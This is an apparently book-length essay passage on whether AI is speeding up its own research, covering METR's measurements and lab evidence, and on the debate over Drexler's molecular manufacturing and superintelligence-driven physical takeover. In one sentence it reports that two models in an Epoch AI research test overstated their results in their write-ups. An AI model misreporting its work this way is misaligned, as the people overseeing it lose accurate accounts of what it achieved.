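Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly let models generate their own training data and learn from whether their attempts succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, and it is promising for AI research because a system can test whether a change makes training faster. It is harder in biology, where testing an idea may require a slow and expensive experiment.

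*Human judgement.* *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, most only months old. It finds that AI systems improve themselves most successfully where something can check the results reliably, such as a program that verifies proofs, and least successfully where the model has to judge its own work. People still choose most of the research directions. Better checking would relieve them of some of that work, but someone would still have to decide what is worth checking.

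More AI labour may not make up for poor judgement. Tadepalli points out that the simple version of Jones's model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A company with a million mediocre AIs doing research might be in a similar position to someone who hired the students.

Training a leading AI system can take three months or more. In Burtsev's model, this delay caps the speed of the feedback, however much research is done. If each gain produces a gain twice as large in the next system, and each new system takes six months to develop, the effect of an early gain can at most double every six months. The cap rises only if the development cycle gets shorter.

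Thorstad notes that the best circuits have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly causes overheating, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts constrain hardware more than software, but software has limits too. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the chip better.

Chan and colleagues accept that returns must eventually fall below one for such reasons, but the level of progress at which this happens matters a great deal. In Burtsev's simplest model of a ceiling, if the feedback starts out twice as strong as acceleration requires, the acceleration ends halfway to the ceiling. Because he measures progress in multiples, halfway to a ceiling a million times above today's level would be a thousandfold improvement.

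### Ways around a bottleneck

AI researchers might need fewer large experiments if they could learn more from small ones. If they can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. Developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones.

However, predictions from small experiments would have to keep getting better, not improve just once. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage, even a thousandfold one, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because research runs into the same limit at a higher level. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem either. They make experiments and the largest models more powerful in the same proportion, so a full-size experiment still takes as many chips as before.

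Developers can also get around these limits by buying more chips. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power and data to improve AI further. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, these economic loops add to the software loops, so their combined strength could exceed one even if the software loops alone fall short.

But the explosion would then have to wait for factories, power stations and data centres, and could hardly happen within weeks. AI companies still get most of the money they spend from investors rather than customers, and those investors could lose patience. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anyone who relies on this reply gives up the idea of a machine that improves itself on the chips it already has.

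An acceleration can also matter a great deal even if it ends. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a hyperbola can describe part of a curve well even if the curve later flattens out. If it flattens only after an improvement of many orders of magnitude, that will be little help to people living through the steep part.

Even a loop that gradually slows down can have a large effect. If λ = 0.7 and β = 1, as before, and the arrival of capable AI researchers suddenly raises research effort tenfold, progress immediately becomes five times as fast. It then slows, but software improves more than 200-fold before progress returns to its original pace. If software had been doubling every 4.5 months, this improvement would take about 17 months, compared with 35 at the original pace.

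This calculation extrapolates a long way, since Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year. They also warn that some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers there are. A shortage of chips could also make the jump in effort smaller. But the calculation does not require an intelligence explosion, because each doubling takes longer than the one before. Even so, a government that had allowed three years to prepare for those changes would have less than half that time.

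## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Under the loop rule, AI progress speeds up by itself only if the combined strength of the feedback loops exceeds one. Cunningham and colleagues turned this rule into a test that a laboratory could apply to two successive models. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive, progress there could accelerate without more staff or chips.

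The 15% comes from two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They also assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index as much as the same percentage increase in computing power, and in past models 1% more computing power went with about 0.065 more points. With returns of one, each 1% gain in efficiency has to bring 1% more research effort to keep growth constant. So 0.065 points must be worth 1% more effort, and a whole point about 15%.

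Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% a point, compounded. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The 9% comes from spreading that fourfold gain over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

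The 9% could easily be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold gain as very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost AI but could each fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. Research also needs chips, so even a true fourfold gain for employees would raise total research effort less than fourfold.

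On the other hand, 9% is an average. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight had added 15%, the total would still be nearly fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year instead of threefold. That would imply higher returns to research and lower the threshold to about 9%, the same as the estimated gain. But research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total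 research effort also grew sixfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given a reason to take the faster estimates seriously. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and outsiders have typically overestimated that figure. If the models became this good with less computing power than people thought, the algorithms must have improved more than people thought. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so his account doesn't rule out a compute bottleneck.

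### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measurements are based on tests of AI models rather than surveys. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert takes on each of a set of tasks, has models try the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the length of the task. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

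In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at 27 hours might then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

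Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but it matters little for models whose horizons are already many hours long.

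Time horizons at work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of agents in the company's own research rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The task length at which agents succeeded half the time was therefore roughly two or three hours, not 27. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

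In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that METR's chart overstates what AI can do in real research by a wide and growing margin. He is right that success on tidy tasks is a poor guide to success on messy ones. But both of OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months, so its data also show rapid improvement.

Neither set of figures shows what caused the improvement. A constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, and developers were adding staff and chips throughout, which could also explain it. Finding out whether AI is responsible requires evidence from inside an AI laboratory.

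### Two years of progress in one

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes this conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

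The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. After October 2025, its models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

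METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check this guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

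METR's report changed forecasts quickly. Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes the update as a reaction to METR's report, so the update shouldn't count as a second measurement.

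A doubling of speed is also not the same as self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a company's models went from gaining 10 points a year on some index to gaining 20. If they keep gaining 20, AI has given the company one large boost. If they gain 35 the next year and 60 the year after, with no growth in staff or chips, the acceleration is sustaining itself. METR found one change of slope, at a company whose staff and computing power were still growing. Burtsev warns that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because a loop only just above the threshold would at first look like ordinary improvement.

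### A steady rate at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

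Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the interview at the end of November.

Kavukcuoglu and his company's report can both be right. Keeping up a steady pace takes more and more research effort, as it did with Moore's Law, and AI may be supplying the extra effort that Google DeepMind would otherwise have had to hire people for. A steady rate would then show that the loop exists but is too weak to accelerate progress. On the narrower question of whether progress had accelerated by October, the index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

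### Tests of original research

Several groups have tested whether agents can make discoveries in AI research on their own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are little evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

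In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results.

METR ran a more finely graded test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% improvement had cost about $2,500 of human work. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, which at that rate would pay for about a 4% improvement by people. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the time by 1.5%, GPT-5.5 improved it by 1%, and two older models made no real progress.

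These samples are small, and stronger models have appeared since, but METR's update of November 2026 found a similar weakness in newer models. METR asked them to design tests of AI that its staff could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR therefore found that models lacked some of the judgement that research requires, even though it also found horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

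### Faster tasks and faster progress

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different quantities. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup is not the same as the whole company's.

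Even if the figure of 12 were accurate for some tasks, progress could speed up far less. Suppose coding takes 40 of every 100 hours of research work and AI makes it 12 times as fast. The work then takes about 63 hours instead of 100, so it goes only 1.6 times as fast overall. Researchers may also have to wait for experiments to finish, and some of the extra code may not be worth writing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

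OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team that would accept this trade expects 60 people with agents to do at least as much as 100 without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is still an opinion, but the question is more revealing because researchers had to weigh AI against something they value. The implied gain is far below fourfold or twelvefold.

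### Narrow and broad gains

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from *broad* capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Chalmers similarly separated the ability to build better systems from the abilities people care about. The feedback loop needs only narrow capability.

The data fit this distinction quite well. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks, and METR says the index could therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Agents did poorly on the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, which required original ideas or judgements about what counts as a good result.

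If the gains stay narrow, they can also run out. Once AI has made some parts of training very cheap, the parts it can't improve account for nearly all of the cost. Progress would be very fast for a while and then almost stop, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

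A narrow acceleration might still become a broad one. A system that only works to raise benchmark scores could discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help with surgery or management as much as with programming. An intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense requires narrow gains to transfer to other fields in some such way.

### The interests of those who measure

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that stand to gain from them. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published an earlier set of figures on its use of AI, all unaudited, days after filing to go public.

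But Anthropic also had reasons to play the acceleration down. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

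The redactions are just as ambiguous. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That reason is believable, but readers still have to trust METR on the 80%.

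METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. It also employs Cunningham, so the September calibration and the November assessment come from related groups. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which would make its conclusion less likely to be wishful thinking.

Researchers' opinions call for similar caution. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who may know more about the newest systems or may have a stronger motive to believe in them.

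The sample can't show what the field as a whole thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten more through personal connections and recommendations. But seventeen interviewees expected companies to keep more and more of their strongest research systems for internal use, which matters for the measurements. A year later, METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher than the company's own published figure of 1.7 because METR had included unreleased models. Measurements that use only public models may therefore detect an acceleration late.

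### Evidence to look for

Some observations would make a self-sustaining acceleration more likely:

- The rate of progress increases again with each of the next few generations of models, although staff and computing power grow no faster than before.
- A laboratory randomly gives some teams a model one index point better than the one other teams use, with the same number of chips, and the first group makes at least 15% more research progress. The 15% would need updating as better data on algorithms and research effort come in.
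- Agents match a new human training method that they have not seen, or METR's staff start using tests that AI designed.

Others would count against it:

- Anthropic's progress stays at about twice its old rate while its models keep improving.
- The speed-up fades when deliveries of new chips slow down.
- Each extra index point helps researchers less than the one before.
- Scores in programming and mathematics keep climbing, but people still have to steer most of the research.

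Companies already hold much of the necessary information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. OpenAI has said that governments should require laboratories to report such indicators.

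## Molecular manufacturing as an example of technical criticism

Even if such figures show AI research accelerating by itself, the acceleration will be in software. Many singularity forecasts also assume that great intelligence would bring rapid control over matter, and the older ones usually based this assumption on molecular manufacturing. The debate over whether that technology could work has been far more technical than Carrico's dispute with the transhumanists, and experiments have begun to settle parts of it.

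### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed *mechanosynthesis* instead. A machine would hold a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot and press it there until a bond formed. Machines could repeat this step to build gears, bearings and motors out of diamond or similarly stiff materials, and then assemble those parts into more machines. Drexler introduced the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992).

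Building anything large enough to see would take an enormous number of steps. In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, Jones (2008) estimated that a human cell contains about 10^14 atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells. Drexler expected each machine to perform about a million steps a second, because an arm a millionth as long has a millionth as far to move. Even if every step placed one atom, a single machine would need about three years to build one cell, and building a pancreas in a day would take about 93 trillion machines.

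Drexler's answer was that the machines would make more machines. *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online*, a sympathetic summary, says they could copy themselves once an hour. At that rate, one machine would become 93 trillion in just under two days. Drexler later proposed desktop factories instead of free-roaming replicators, but factories that build factories would multiply in the same way.

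Robert Freitas, one of Drexler's main followers, and the engineer J. Storrs Hall each estimated that mature molecular manufacturing could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) equates this to an annual output of about 160 times America's present GDP. But both estimates assume that the technology already works.

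### Fingers, enzymes and the wrong reaction

The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such a machine would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction. He argued that these fingers would be too fat to fit into so small a space, because they are also made of atoms, and too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

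Drexler replied in an open letter, which Baum (2003) presented with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to one another. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. Smalley's original argument therefore did not apply to Drexler's design.

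Smalley then challenged the comparison with enzymes, writing that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and so can't make steel, a silicon crystal or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

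Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have now tested that objection for a few reactions. They stand specially designed molecules upright on a surface to serve as tools. They then lower a flat silicon chip onto the exposed end of one tool, with no voltage applied, and pull it away. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used a tool that carried a pair of carbon atoms. The tool left the pair on the chip in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the other attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead.

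Smalley was right that simply pressing molecules together often gives the wrong product. But Drexler had said that chemists could change the molecules or their surroundings, and both changes worked. When Blue and colleagues replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, the tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues covered the chip with hydrogen except at the target, and the original tool then placed its carbon pair correctly 93% of the time. Neither group needed an enzyme or water. But the list of reliable reactions is still very short, so Smalley's last point stands for now.

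### Jones's objections and the replies

Jones made a broader case in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, where he suggested research that might solve each problem. He compared the post to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal, but give the applicants $2 million for preliminary studies and ask them to come back in two years.

Freitas and his collaborator Ralph Merkle replied to Jones's 2008 article in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008), calling several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". ("Diamondoid" means built like diamond.) Jones answered them point by point in Soft Machines' *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*.

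*Thermal motion.* At room temperature the atoms in every solid vibrate, and the molecules of a liquid constantly knock small objects about (Brownian motion). A steel gear is too big for this to matter, but a gear a few atoms thick would constantly bend and stretch. Aluminium foil is floppy although it is about 60,000 atoms thick, so a strut five atoms across would be useless. Diamond is much stiffer, and Drexler calculated that a diamond arm could hold its tip steady to within an atom's width. Jones accepted the calculation but doubted that it was enough, because all the other parts and their mountings would wobble too. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that diamondoid motors, unlike biological ones, don't need thermal noise to run. Jones agreed, and said that the noise would then only do harm. Simulating a fairly complex machine and its mountings at room temperature would show how much harm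 the noise does.

*Surface forces.* A cube shrunk to a millionth of its width has a million times as much surface for its volume. Forces between surfaces, which engineers can usually ignore, then dominate. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), Jones wrote that a nanoscale submarine in the bloodstream would probably stick to the first surface it met. Proteins would also stick to the submarine. Freitas and Merkle replied that chemists can already make surfaces that resist proteins, and that diamond is known to be compatible with the body. According to Jones, the best coatings work well in laboratory glassware but much less well in living bodies, and nobody fully understands why. Blood tolerates diamond partly because a fairly harmless protein sticks to it first. His evidence shows that existing coatings fall short, but it doesn't rule out a better one.

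Small diamond parts may not keep their designed shape, because atoms at a surface have neighbours on one side only and often rearrange themselves. Designers of diamond gears had assumed that a shape would last if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was badly strained. Freitas and Merkle said that most tiny diamonds keep their structure if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the loose bonds at the surface. But Jones cited quantum simulations in which capped diamonds 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across rearranged their surfaces by themselves, even at low temperature. Larger or differently shaped parts might keep their shape, but only calculations or experiments on each design can show which do.

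*Friction.* When parts slide past each other, some of their energy turns into random vibration, which is heat. Jones noted that researchers who simulated sliding diamond surfaces found much more friction than *Nanosystems* had estimated. Freitas and Merkle cited superlubricity, an experimentally observed effect in which friction almost vanishes because the atoms of two surfaces don't line up. But the effect requires rigid surfaces, and Jones expected nanoscale parts to be rather floppy. Here too, neither side had a simulation of a complete working mechanism.

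Drexler's power source is an electrostatic motor, turned by the attraction and repulsion of electric charges. According to *Nanosystems*, it would spin 48 billion times a minute, and a cubic millimetre of such motors would deliver a megawatt. If friction turned 1% of that into heat, the cubic millimetre would give off 10 kilowatts, about as much as five electric heaters. Jones complained that Drexler had given only an outline. The motor picks up charge through electrons that jump across a tiny gap, and the current depends so steeply on the width of the gap that thermal motion could disrupt it. Jones asked for a design specified down to the atom, which Freitas and Merkle did not offer in their short letter.

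The machinery has to run in a near-perfect vacuum because stray molecules would react with its exposed parts. Yet a medical robot must exchange molecules with the blood around it. Freitas and Merkle said that most products are made in cleaner conditions than they are used in. Jones replied that a computer chip works in a dusty office because only electrical signals go in and out. A nanobot would need a valve that admits one kind of molecule and keeps out practically all water and oxygen, and he had seen no convincing design for one. One of his readers suggested feeding the machines gases purified by ordinary industrial methods, which might well work in a factory but wouldn't help a robot in the bloodstream.

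To get from present tools to molecular manufacturing, Freitas wanted to start with probe microscopes, which move single atoms with a fine needle. Drexler preferred to start with soft machines made of proteins or similar molecules and use them to build hard ones. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* includes the reply that Jones and Drexler agree more than they seem to, since Drexler's first paper proposed protein engineering. They agree about the first stage, but Jones could not see how a wet, flexible technology would ever turn into a dry, rigid one, because each destroys the conditions that the other needs.

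Jones granted that none of his objections proved anything impossible, but added that what the laws of physics allow may still be unlikely. The claim that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics" appeared on the contents page of IEEE Spectrum, and the Foresight Institute pointed out that Jones had never written it. So he, Freitas and Merkle largely agreed about what the problems were, but disagreed about how likely anyone was to solve them.

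That agreement is a good sign that the criticism is substantive. Freitas and Merkle worked Jones's points into the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a list of the research they thought their own project needed. Nobody could have used the charge that transhumanists are afraid of death in this way, because it isn't about a technical problem.

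Jones also checked Kurzweil's sources, a check that any reader with access to a library can repeat. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2030 nanobots would provide completely convincing virtual reality, and had cited research on electronics that could communicate with nerve cells without touching them. In one of the two papers, the nerve cells had to grow directly on the transistors. In the other, researchers had attached tiny crystals to nerve cells but had not communicated with them.

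### What living cells prove

Drexler's best argument was that nanomachines already exist. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Human ribosomes add about two a second, whereas a laboratory machine takes two and a half minutes to add one. Jones accepted this, and in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* he answered "Yes" to the question of whether people will be able to make machines that work at the level of single molecules.

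But the machines in cells are soft, unlike scaled-down gears and pistons, and they exploit conditions that would disrupt a diamond gearbox. Brownian motion delivers molecules to where the cell needs them, and surface forces help proteins to fold and to assemble themselves into larger structures. Jones concluded that engineers should copy these principles.

Cells therefore prove that nanomachines are possible, but not that rigid ones are. They don't count against rigid ones either, just as birds didn't count against aeroplanes. A diamond nanomachine might outperform a ribosome, but studying ribosomes can't show whether it would.

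### The record up to 2026

On Soft Machines, Jones reported Anissimov's forecast of 2015 to 2025 and called it conservative by the standards of some believers. But he rightly called a timeline of 15 years "simply not credible" in the comments under his six challenges.

The missed date is weaker evidence about the technology itself, because few people had worked on it. Freitas and Merkle counted "zero years" of intense research on diamondoid machines. Jones thought that unfair, since both had held research jobs in the field and more than 1,300 papers had cited Don Eigler's 1990 work on moving single atoms. But GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics paid the subject little explicit attention. When an interviewer asked Jones about progress on his six challenges, he knew of some simulation work, which had stopped around 2008, and of nothing on the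 motor or the valve. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, agreed in *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* that the issues remained "largely unanswered".

In December 2025, the last month of Anissimov's period, the Ottawa company's researchers released a paper on their method. Thanabalasingam, Barrera and colleagues (2026) describe using it to remove single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. By the summer of 2026, their colleagues had also removed silicon atoms, arranged nine carbon pairs in an X, and lengthened a carbon pair into a chain of four atoms. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the main papers, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* connects the experiments to their two decades of theoretical work.

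Their old list of challenges provides a measure of this progress. It includes experiments that remove hydrogen, place a carbon pair, and carry out two or more such steps at one site, all by mechanical force alone and preferably on diamond. The company has done all three on silicon. Nobody has met a later challenge on the list, which is to build a three-dimensional diamondoid structure.

Reliability is also far below what a machine part would require. At a 93% success rate per step, there is only about an even chance that nine placements in a row will all succeed. The list includes gears and bearings of up to 10,000 atoms. Placing those atoms two at a time would take 5,000 steps, and the process could fail only about once in 7,000 steps to have an even chance of making a perfect part. The tool that succeeded in all 163 attempts might still have a failure rate of one in 50. Researchers can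 correct some errors, as Blue and colleagues did by picking up stray silicon atoms, so a factory might tolerate more failures.

Nanotechnology based on softer materials has advanced further. Researchers fold DNA into chosen three-dimensional shapes and design new proteins. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous digest, reports that a company has formed to sell small designed proteins that act on receptors in the body. But nobody has built a diamond gearbox atom by atom, a nanofactory, or a mechanosynthetic machine that can copy itself.

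### What a superintelligence could change

Someone who expects superhuman AI may reply that all these problems are hard only for people. Works in Progress quotes a similar argument from the physicist David Deutsch, that if the laws of physics permit something, only not knowing how can stop people from doing it. Jones, however, wrote in a forecast for the *Observer* that "some stubborn physics" stands in the way of the singularity. Some of the obstacles are due to missing knowledge, and others to the laws of physics.

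| Obstacle | What better thinking could supply | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal motion | Designs that tolerate it | The motion itself, at any given temperature |
| Surface forces | Better coatings | Strong attraction between small parts |
| Unstable parts | Calculations of which shapes last | Tests of the finished parts |
| Friction | Surfaces that slide more easily | Some waste heat to remove |
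| Motor and valve | Complete designs | Building and testing them |
| Path from present tools | A shorter series of steps | Making each tool with the one before |

A superintelligence could not stop atoms from moving at room temperature. It could work in the cold, as the Ottawa researchers do at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where atoms have about a seventy-fifth as much thermal energy. But Jones thought machines confined to a cold vacuum would have almost no economic importance. That may be too pessimistic about factories, which could make things in the cold for use elsewhere, but confinement to a cold vacuum would seriously limit medical robots.

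The carbon experiments give some idea of how far calculation can replace testing. When the chip pulls away from the tool, the carbon pair changes sides or stays put depending on which of two bonds breaks. Blue and colleagues calculated bond strengths of 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, a difference of about half a per cent, and could not predict the result with confidence. Their redesigned tool made the difference ten times as large, and they correctly predicted that it would favour removing silicon. A machine with better theory might have predicted both results and saved hundreds of trials. But it would still have needed an instrument to determine the state of the actual chip, including its defects and any stray molecules on it.

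So superhuman AI could probably shorten the work a great deal, but not do all of it by thinking. As with the experiments that may hold up AI research, people or machines would have to build the apparatus, run it and wait for the results. Once a self-copying machine existed, 47 doublings could take as little as two days, so nearly all of the delay would come before the first machine was built. If AI cut that delay from fifty years to five, it would transform the world's prospects, but a forecast of physical takeover within weeks would still be wrong.

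A superintelligence might not need diamond machines. It could design proteins, whose basic machinery already works and copies itself in every living cell, or it could use ordinary robots and factories. Even if Jones is right on every point, his objections rule out only one way for intelligence to gain physical power. A forecaster who proposes another way has to answer the objections to it. If he says only that the superintelligence will find a way, he avoids Jones's objections but offers no mechanism that anyone can test.

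## What separates a large effect from a superlative one

Brian Wang wanted more from the critics in 2007 than a testable mechanism. On Soft Machines, he asked for a rule of the form "because of A, B and C" that would let anyone class some technologies as superlative and others as ordinary. He also asked what people should do differently about a technology once they had classed it as superlative.

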